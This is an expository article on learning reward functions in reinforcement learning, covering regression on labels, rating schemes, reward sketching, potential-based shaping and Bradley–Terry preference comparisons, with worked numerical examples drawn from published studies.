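# Learning reward functions by regression on labels, preference comparisons and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

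## What it means to learn a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes it favour actions that lead to more reward over time. A designer usually writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. Reward learning is for tasks where nobody knows how to write that rule. An algorithm infers the reward function from information that people supply, and the agent then trains on the inferred function.

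Regression on reward labels learns from numerical scores that people give to behaviour. Learning from preference comparisons uses people's judgments of which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses demonstrations of the task and infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. All three methods produce a reward function, so we can compare how close each comes to the true reward, meaning the reward function that expresses what the designer or user wants.

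### The decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, and they depend only on the current state and action. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and the reward function R assigns each transition a number R(s, a, s′). The starting state is drawn from a separate distribution.

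A run of states and actions is a trajectory. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + γR(s_1, a_1, s_2) + γ²R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + …,

where the subscripts count time steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps later.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is its average return over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's actions and the dynamics. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and more than one policy can be optimal. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q*.

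*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes reward learning as this same process with R removed. The learner typically knows the states, actions and discount factor, learns the dynamics only by acting in the environment, and must learn R from human data.

### Why anyone would learn a reward

Unlike games, most tasks do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, mentions "socially acceptable" behaviour as another goal that is hard to specify.

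A reward function that roughly approximates the intended goal can be worse than it looks. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

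A person could watch the agent and assign rewards directly, but Christiano and colleagues rule this out because reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and judging it all would take too much human time. A learned reward function can score all of that experience after people have judged a small part of it, less than 1% of the agent's interactions in the paper's experiments.

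An agent with access to demonstrations can also copy the behaviour without inferring a reward. The argument against this is that a copied policy is tied to the circumstances in which the expert acted. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the road layout changes, for example, a reward that expresses good driving still applies, and the agent can retrain on it. Learned rewards may not transfer this well in practice.

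### What each approach receives

Regression on reward labels learns from short trajectory segments, each labelled with a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which the number is a rating from 1 to 10. Christiano and colleagues, as a check on their main method, ran a variant that used the segment's true total reward. Preference comparison learns from pairs of segments, with a verdict on each pair. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. AIRL learns from an expert's trajectories, without scores or verdicts. In a benchmark of all three approaches, Gleave and colleagues gave it 100,000 time steps from a policy that they had trained on the true reward. Only AIRL learns from demonstrations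 in the strict sense. Ratings and comparisons can be just as informative when the behaviour is clumsy or random, because the label provides the information, whereas AIRL has to assume that the expert was doing well.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Two reward functions can look quite different and still make the same behaviour optimal. Any comparison between a learned reward and the true one has to allow for this.

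Multiplying every reward by a positive number λ does not change which policy has the highest expected return, because it multiplies every return by λ too.

The less obvious case is potential shaping. Take any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state, and add to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over two steps, from x to y to z, the shaping terms are γΦ(y) − Φ(x) and, discounted by one step, γ²Φ(z) − γΦ(y). The γΦ(y) terms cancel in the sum. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(z) − Φ(x) remains, where z is now the last state.

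The term for the last state then disappears as well. If the trajectory never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿ shrinks the term to zero. If the trajectory ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero by definition. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition needed when episodes are finite. Either way, every trajectory that starts in x loses exactly Φ(x), whatever the agent does, so the best option stays the same.

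Klassen's slides give a version of the proof that works state by state. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. The result is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

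This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

Potential-based shaping would have prevented the problem in the bicycle example. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so without discounting, the agent can keep raising its return by going back and forth forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns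 −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as with no bonus. Some individual moves in a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its return by looping to collect them.

The theorem is due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. They also proved a converse: beyond rescaling and potential shaping, any other transformation of the reward may make the agent behave suboptimally, unless one assumes something more about the decision process. The qualification matters, because someone who knows the dynamics can find further harmless changes, for instance to the reward of a transition that never happens. Without that knowledge, the natural definition of sameness is the one Gleave and colleagues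 adopt. Two rewards are equivalent if

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some potential Φ. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under every dynamics and every distribution of starting states.

### A two-cell example

In a small example task, the agent starts in cell s0, where it can quit for a reward of 0 or advance to cell s1, also for 0. From s1 it can quit for 0 or finish for 1. Quitting and finishing both end the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to advance and then finish.

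Now shape the reward with a potential of 1 for s1 and zero everywhere else, including the end of the episode.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit from s0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Advance from s0 to s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Quit from s1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Finish from s1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

There are only three complete trajectories from s0, and each has the same return under the shaped reward as under the true one. This holds even though the shaped reward's values for individual moves seem to describe a different task, since it rewards advancing but not finishing. Quitting at once returns 0 under both rewards. Advancing and then quitting returns 0 under the true reward and 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0 under the shaped one. Advancing and then finishing returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 =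 0.9 under the shaped one.

The returns match exactly because the potential of s0 is zero. If an agent started in s1, both returns would drop by 1, from 1 to 0 for finishing and from 0 to −1 for quitting, but the gap between them would stay the same. Parts of a trajectory have no such guarantee. The single move from s0 to s1 is worth 0 under one reward and 0.9 under the other, which will matter when teachers judge short segments instead of whole episodes.

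The example also shows why the zero at the end of an episode matters. In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because it amounts to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). When episodes end, as they do here, it can change the best policy. If we subtract 2 from the reward of each of the four moves, quitting at once returns −2, while advancing and finishing returns −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9. The best policy is now to quit immediately, because a longer episode incurs the penalty more often.

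### Good behaviour does not prove a good reward

Testing a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and illustrate the problem with an agent that can reach any of three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that A is better than C and C better than B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, as does one trained on the true reward, so watching them doesn't reveal the difference. If something then blocks the way to A, the agent trained on the true reward goes to B, and the other goes to C, the state the user likes least.

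In the two-cell example, the shaped reward was the true reward in another form and would have led to the right choices in any environment. In the A, B, C case, the learned reward is wrong, but the training environment happens never to present the choice it gets wrong. Neither rescaling nor shaping can turn one ranking into the other, since both preserve the order of options from a common starting point.

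The rollout method can also make a correct learned reward look wrong, because the agent may behave badly if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise that reward. For these reasons, Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy.

### Where the approaches divide

Even unlimited data may not settle which reward is the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this partial identifiability in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data. In the two-cell task, an expert who always advances and finishes behaves optimally under both the true and the shaped reward, so more demonstrations will not distinguish them, but an exact label on the move from s0 to s1 will. Similarly, an expert who always goes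 to A doesn't show how B and C rank, while one comparison of B with C corrects the mistake. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that comparisons that can rank any two trajectories leave less ambiguity than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

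Whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes depends partly on its form. The guarantee for shaped rewards holds under any dynamics as long as the shaping term is computed from the state the agent actually reaches. Fu and colleagues point out that a reward stored by state and action alone loses this property, because its values depend on where each action used to lead. Suppose a learner in the two-cell task has recorded a reward of 0.9 for advancing from s0, and someone then blocks the passage so that the agent stays where it is. The agent still receives 0.9 for every attempt, so it will keep trying to advance indefinitely, for a return of 9, when quitting returns 0. If the learner had kept the next state in the formula, the failed attempt would have earned 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.

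All of this assumes that teachers supply the data each method needs, and people may not. Fu and colleagues assume demonstrations from an optimal policy. Christiano and colleagues observe that people can recognise good behaviour in some tasks they could not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. They also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which counts against regression. Even for comparisons, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Gleave and colleagues avoided the problem by generating all their training data from the true reward. Metz and colleagues also simulated their teachers, with adjustable noise, and encouraged studies with human subjects to find out how much noise is realistic for each type of feedback.

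## Regression on reward labels

The most direct way to learn a reward function is to ask people for its values. A person scores pieces of behaviour, and a model, usually a neural network, learns to predict the scores from these labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) note in *RLHF-Blender* that ratings are comparatively easy to use because a reward model can be trained directly to predict them.

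Regression also does not require a model of how a person chooses between behaviours. An algorithm that learns from comparisons needs a formula linking the rewards of two behaviours to the probability that the person prefers one of them. Regression only requires that the labels equal the reward on average.

Scores also show how much better one state is than another. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, and the agent can either take B for certain or accept an even chance of A or C. The order alone does not determine which it should choose. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, the agent should take B, but if they are 10, 1 and 0, it should gamble. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information and does not show whether either behaviour is good. A rater who dislikes both clips can only pick the less bad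 one.

Scores also provide comparisons. One hundred scored trajectories form 4,950 pairs, and the scores order every pair that isn't tied. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) base their case for scoring on this in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*. There is some evidence that knowing the strength of a preference also helps. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users indicated with a slider how strongly they preferred one trajectory to another, and the robot learned significantly better than from plain choices. Users still compared pairs, so the experiment supports asking for the strength of a preference but not necessarily for absolute scores.

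### What squared error recovers

Suppose the teacher labels n transitions. Write x_i for the i-th transition and y_i for its score. The model r minimises the mean squared error

L(r) = (1/n) Σ (y_i − r(x_i))².

To find the best prediction, take one transition that has m labels, y_1 to y_m. The model must assign it a single number c, which contributes Σ (y_j − c)² to the total. The derivative with respect to c is −2 Σ (y_j − c), and this is zero when c is the average of the labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimiser is therefore

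r(x) = E[y | x],

the average score that teachers give to x.

Averaging over many labels removes random error but not bias. If each label is the true reward R(x) plus a systematic error b(x) and noise that averages to zero, the fitted reward approaches R(x) + b(x) as teachers supply more labels. Testing on held-out labels does not reveal the bias, because those labels contain it too.

A bias in the labels that amounts to potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal. But if a teacher gives extra points for progress and forgets to subtract them when the agent goes backwards, the agent can earn points by repeatedly losing and regaining the same ground, as it could with the bicycle reward.

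### Single transitions and whole segments

A label on a single transition is the most informative kind, but it is hard for the teacher to give. One step of a simulated robot lasts a fraction of a second, and Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation. The teacher also has to score the step itself and ignore what it leads to.

Most systems therefore ask for one score per segment and require the predicted rewards to add up to it. Metz and colleagues use segments of up to 50 steps and minimise

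L(r) = (1/n) Σ (v(ξ) − Σ r(x))²,

where v(ξ) is the score of segment ξ and the inner sum runs over the steps x in the segment. One number now constrains a sum of up to 50 predictions. The model has to work out from many different segments which steps earned the score.

A run's return does not determine the reward for each move. In the two-cell task from the previous section, advancing and then finishing returns 0.9 under both the true and the shaped reward, so a score of 0.9 for the complete run fits both. It also fits a reward of 0.45 for advancing and 0.5 for finishing. A label on the advancing move alone would distinguish the three reward functions.

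Learning the shaped reward instead of the true one does no harm, but learning other rewards that fit the same score can. For example, a model could assign 0.9 to advancing and 0 to finishing, as the shaped reward does, but also assign 0 to quitting from s1, which nobody has scored. The agent would then earn no more by finishing than by quitting. Scoring a second run, in which the agent advances and then quits, rules this reward out. The return of that run is 0, so if advancing earns 0.9, quitting from s1 must earn −1.

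The model also has to discount rewards in the same way as the teacher. If the label is the discounted return of 0.9 but the model sums its rewards without discounting, the true reward gives 0 + 1 = 1 and no longer fits the label, while the shaped reward still does. Metz and colleagues' formula has this kind of mismatch, since they derived their simulated ratings from discounted returns but sum the predicted rewards without discounting.

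### Reward sketching

Reward sketching lets one person label every frame of a video, at a rate of hundreds of frames per minute. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues developed it for a robot arm that handles objects in a basket (*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, 2019). The annotator moves through a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing the task. The top of the range is only for frames in which the robot has succeeded.

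Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds. The researchers then applied the learned rewards to all their recordings, about 38,000 episodes with blocks and 36,500 with soft objects, including other tasks and random movement. They trained the agents on these recordings.

With ordinary blocks, the robot succeeded in 80% of lifting trials and 60% of stacking trials. With green objects absent from the training data, the rates were 50% and 40%. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten starting arrangements. The robot lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 trials. In a separate experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key while a person kept refining the reward. Its success rate passed 80% within eight hours, with sketches of 100 demonstrations and about 65 further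 episodes.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) cites Cabi and colleagues' work as an example of supervised regression, but Cabi and colleagues did not fit the sketched curves directly. Their annotators agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often disagreed on the overall scale, so the researchers trained the model mainly on order. If one frame's sketched value is more than 0.2 above another's from the same episode, the loss penalises the model unless it predicts a difference of at least 0.1 in the same direction. A further penalty pushes predictions to 0.9 or more for successful frames and to 0.7 or less for the rest. The robot results are good evidence for sketching as a way to collect labels, but they do not show that squared error on the sketched values would have worked.

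Sketching also requires visible progress towards a goal. Cabi and colleagues expect it to be hard for walking, which repeats the same cycle, and for tasks in which the right speed varies.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

Rating-based reinforcement learning asks people to sort behaviour into a few classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In the version that White and colleagues introduced, a rater watches one short clip at a time. The model adds up its predicted rewards for the clip and rescales the total so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B_0 = 0 to B_n = 1 divide this range into n classes, numbered from 0. The model gives class i the probability

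Q(i) = exp[−k(G − B_i)(G − B_{i+1})] / Σ_j exp[−k(G − B_j)(G − B_{j+1})],

where G is the rescaled total and a larger k stands for a less noisy rater. The exponent is positive only if G lies between the two boundaries of the class, and it is highest halfway between them. With five equally wide classes and k = 30, a clip with G = 0.3 has a probability of about 62% of landing in the second-lowest class and 19% for each class next to it.

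Training minimizes a cross-entropy loss, rather than squared error, to raise the probability of the classes that raters chose. Unlike plain regression, this method assumes a model of how raters choose.

White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. In 30-minute sessions, participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, and they found rating less demanding. The study used only two classes, so it did not measure how fast people can give fine-grained scores. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that such coarse feedback is popular with non-experts because they only have to click a plus or a minus. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips using two to eight classes. Agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight, but there were only three runs for each number of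 classes.

Metz and colleagues trained each of their reward models on 10,000 segments with simulated ratings. At 14 ratings per minute, one person would need about 12 hours to rate that many segments.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, find that the earlier loss moves the predicted total of every clip towards the middle of its class, although clips in the same class can differ in quality. They prove that the true reward may therefore fail to minimise the loss, even if the ratings contain no errors.

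R4 takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks the trajectories by predicted return and computes the mean squared error between the ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories with ratings 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. In practice, R4 uses a smooth version of ranking so that gradient-based training works.

If the ratings are free of errors, the model can represent the true reward and the ranks are exact, then a reward minimises this loss if and only if it gives every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. The true reward does this, but so do rewards with the right order and the wrong magnitudes. In a study with eight participants, who gave 100 ratings per task, agents learned faster and reached higher returns with R4 than with the earlier loss on both tasks.

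### Problems with rating scales

People use rating scales differently. The eight participants could choose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. These differences matter most when raters see different behaviour. If a lenient rater gives 8 to ordinary clips and a strict rater gives 5 to other clips that are just as ordinary, regression with squared error attributes the three-point gap to whatever distinguishes the two sets of clips.

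A single rater's standards can also rise as the agent improves, so a competent clip late in training may get the same score as a clumsy early one. White and colleagues also warn that tiredness and inattention make ratings less consistent.

One remedy is to give raters fixed points of reference. Liu and colleagues ask raters to score whole trajectories from 0 to 10, show them relevant trajectories they have already scored, and let them correct old scores. White and colleagues instead adapt the class boundaries so that the model places as many clips in each class as the rater did. A lenient rater then has a wide "good" class, though this works less well if the data come from several raters.

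The other remedy is to rely less on the exact scores. Cabi et al. and Kharyal et al. train mainly on the order of the scores. Liu et al. convert scores into comparisons and use the size of the gap only as a measure of confidence. With their settings, a one-point gap becomes a 94% preference for the higher-scored trajectory, and an eight-point gap becomes 99.5%. None of these systems, nor that of White et al., fits raw human scores by squared error. They keep the convenience of rating one behaviour at a time but lose much of the information about magnitude that made scores attractive.

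Bounded scales also flatten differences at the ends. Once a rater has given a 10, anything better also gets a 10, so the fitted reward gives the agent no incentive to improve further. Random error compresses the scale even below that point. If a rater is right half the time and otherwise two points too high or too low, equally often, a clip that deserves 8 gets 8 on average, but a clip that deserves 10 gets 9.5, because the scale cuts off the errors above 10. The average difference between the two clips is then 1.5 points instead of 2, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

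A finer scale helps only as long as people can use it consistently. In simulated experiments, Kharyal and colleagues adjust the scale as the agent learns. They start with several narrow classes for poor trajectories, later merge these into one low class, and add a new class when a trajectory falls outside the current range.

### Large rewards and missing labels

Without a bounded scale, large rewards can dominate the fit. A 10% error on a segment worth 100 adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100% error on a segment worth 1 adds only 1. The model can then get most small rewards wrong and still have a low loss. Christiano and colleagues blame the varying scale of rewards for regression's poor results in their simulated robot tasks, even though the labels were exact segment totals.

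In Atari games, they avoided the difficulty by clipping the rewards, so the model effectively predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. They did not consider clipping suitable for the robot tasks, where relative magnitudes matter. Dividing all labels by the same constant does not help either, because it preserves their relative sizes. Limiting the range to protect the small rewards brings back the problem of saturation.

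Finally, squared error constrains the model only where there are labels. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so the predicted reward is likely to be arbitrary. More realistic gaps appear when an agent learns behaviour not seen when the labels were collected. Because the agent seeks high predicted rewards, it tends to find behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Cabi and colleagues saw this in early rounds of training, when their reward models gave high values to undesired behaviour and the agents exploited it.

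The usual answer is to keep labelling while the agent learns. Cabi and colleagues had annotators sketch the episodes in which the errors appeared, retrained the reward model and then trained a new agent, typically two or three times per task. They also had annotators sketch episodes from other tasks to cover more situations. Models trained on comparisons also need new labels as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

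## Learning from preference comparisons

A teacher who compares two clips only has to say which is better, without rating either on a scale, so a lenient teacher and a strict one can give the same answer. If a teacher's standards rise during a long session, they rise for both clips. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores.

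The teacher can also judge a task she cannot do herself, such as steering a one-legged robot through a backflip. Because the clips show the agent's recent behaviour, they can include tricks for collecting predicted reward that an expert's demonstrations would not show, and the teacher can vote against them.

### From choices to rewards

To learn a reward from choices, an algorithm needs a formula that links the two, and most systems use the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the difference between two competitors' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

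Christiano and colleagues treat two segments as the competitors and use the sum of the predicted rewards along each segment as its score. If these sums are G_1 and G_2, the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

P = exp(G_1) / [exp(G_1) + exp(G_2)].

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(G_1) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_1 − G_2))),

so only the difference between the sums matters.

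If the segments have returns of 2 and 1, P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Conversely, if teachers choose segment 1 in 73% of cases, the difference in returns is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The returns could be 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change P. Since the comparisons don't determine this constant, Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero before the agent trains on them.

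We can infer the size of the difference in reward from how often teachers choose each segment only because they sometimes choose the worse one. If they always chose the better segment, we could infer only the order. In practice, teachers don't have to compare the same pair many times, because a single network predicts the rewards for all segments and each answer also affects its predictions for similar ones.

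Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

L = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P),

where μ is 1 if the teacher prefers segment 1, 0 if she prefers segment 2 and 0.5 if she finds them equally good. With P = 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if she chooses segment 1 and 1.31 if she chooses segment 2.

To see how the loss changes the rewards, write D for the difference G_1 − G_2. The derivative of log P with respect to D is 1 − P, and the derivative of log(1 − P) is −P. Therefore

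dL/dD = −μ(1 − P) + (1 − μ)P = P − μ.

For a network with parameters θ, the chain rule gives

∇L = (P − μ) [Σ ∇r(x) over segment 1 − Σ ∇r(x) over segment 2],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and x runs over the steps of each segment. A vote for segment 1 in the example makes P − μ equal to −0.27. Gradient descent then pushes up the predicted reward of every step in segment 1 and pushes down that of every step in segment 2, both with a weight of 0.27. A vote for segment 2 pushes in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.73, because the model considered it less likely.

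This weight cannot exceed 1. With squared error, it grows with the size of the error, so a few segments with large rewards can dominate a regression. Christiano and colleagues further limit the influence of careless answers. They assume that one answer in ten is random and replace P with 0.9P + 0.05, so no single answer can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

The model assumes that every segment has a score and that the scores explain all the choices. Fang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when preferences are cyclic. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

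### The training loop of 2017

Earlier systems by Akrour and colleagues had learned from comparisons in small problems, with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks that learn from complex simulations and video games. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the predicted reward.
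2. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The first clips come from an untrained agent that moves at random. The person answers fewer queries as training goes on, about half as many per unit of time once the agent has twice as much experience. The system trains several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and selects the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. This is a rough way to find informative queries, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

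On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic answers computed from the true reward, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because people had been told to prefer an upright robot. However, the human results come from a single run per task, and one author gave the feedback for two of the tasks.

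The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents improved on most games and matched or beat conventional training on some. In Qbert, however, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

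In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors took 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment. Single frames would have been quicker to judge than clips, but the robot experiments needed far more comparisons of frames to get the same result.

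### Summed reward or regret

In Enduro, an agent trained on human raters' answers outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score, a result that the summed-reward formula does not predict. The score rarely rewarded the second agent's random early attempts, whereas raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even before the agent had passed it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people generally judge segments by how close they come to optimal behaviour. They propose replacing the summed reward, which they call the partial return, with regret. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. The regret of a segment is

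regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)],

summed over its steps. An optimal action adds nothing and a worse action adds the expected return that it gives up. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, with minus the regret as each segment's score:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_2 − regret_1))).

Suppose each step costs 1 and a vehicle is five steps from its goal. Segment 1 takes it two steps closer, and segment 2 takes it two steps further away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. Without discounting or chance, the regret of a segment simplifies to

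V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)].

For segment 1 this is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and for segment 2 it is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose segment 1 about 98% of the time.

The models also treat luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the segment has a high summed reward but still has positive regret, because Q* averages over all the draws and buying the ticket was a bad decision.

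If two complete trajectories start in the same state and involve no chance, the models give the same probabilities, so the dispute is mostly about short segments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper that accepts the argument for regret, simulates comparisons of whole trajectories instead. But this makes it harder to infer which steps made a trajectory better.

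### What summed reward leaves undetermined

Knox and colleagues also ask which model would be more informative if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length always determine which policies are optimal. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model can fail in three situations.

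One is when teachers never make a mistake. If they judge by summed reward, their choices show only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to determine whether a gamble is worth taking, as with states A, B and C in the previous section. If they judge by regret, their choices do determine this. Suppose the safe action is worth 0 and the gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

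This problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can either leave immediately for a reward of −3 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −1 and worse if each has a reward of −2, but in both cases a comparison of single steps ranks a detour step above leaving.

Summed reward also fails when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. In the two-cell task, subtracting 2 from the reward of every move made it best to quit immediately. But the subtraction lowers the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predicted choices between them. The learner therefore can't work out from such comparisons whether to finish the task or give up, however many comparisons people make.

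Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty by removing early endings from their tasks. When a robot fell over, for instance, the episode continued and the agent received a penalty. They said they did this because an early ending would give away information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the weakness of the summed-reward model partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common.

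The remaining failure occurs when segments are a single step long, because the discount factor γ then has no effect on the summed reward. If an agent can receive a reward of 0.95 now or 1 a step later, it should take the smaller reward when γ is 0.9 and wait when γ is 0.99. Comparisons of single steps do not distinguish between these values of γ. This matters less if the designer already knows the discount factor, as Skalse and colleagues assume in their analysis of identifiability.

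The proof for regret uses the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, and no segment can have lower regret. The most preferred segments therefore identify every optimal action. This guarantees the right policies only in the environment where people made the comparisons, a weaker result than recovering the true reward up to shaping and rescaling.

### Tests with people

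To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned to steer a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, where they paid for each move, could collect coins, gained $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of short segments. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

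On held-out answers, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave the subjects' actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model. The difference is modest, but a more direct test also supported the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

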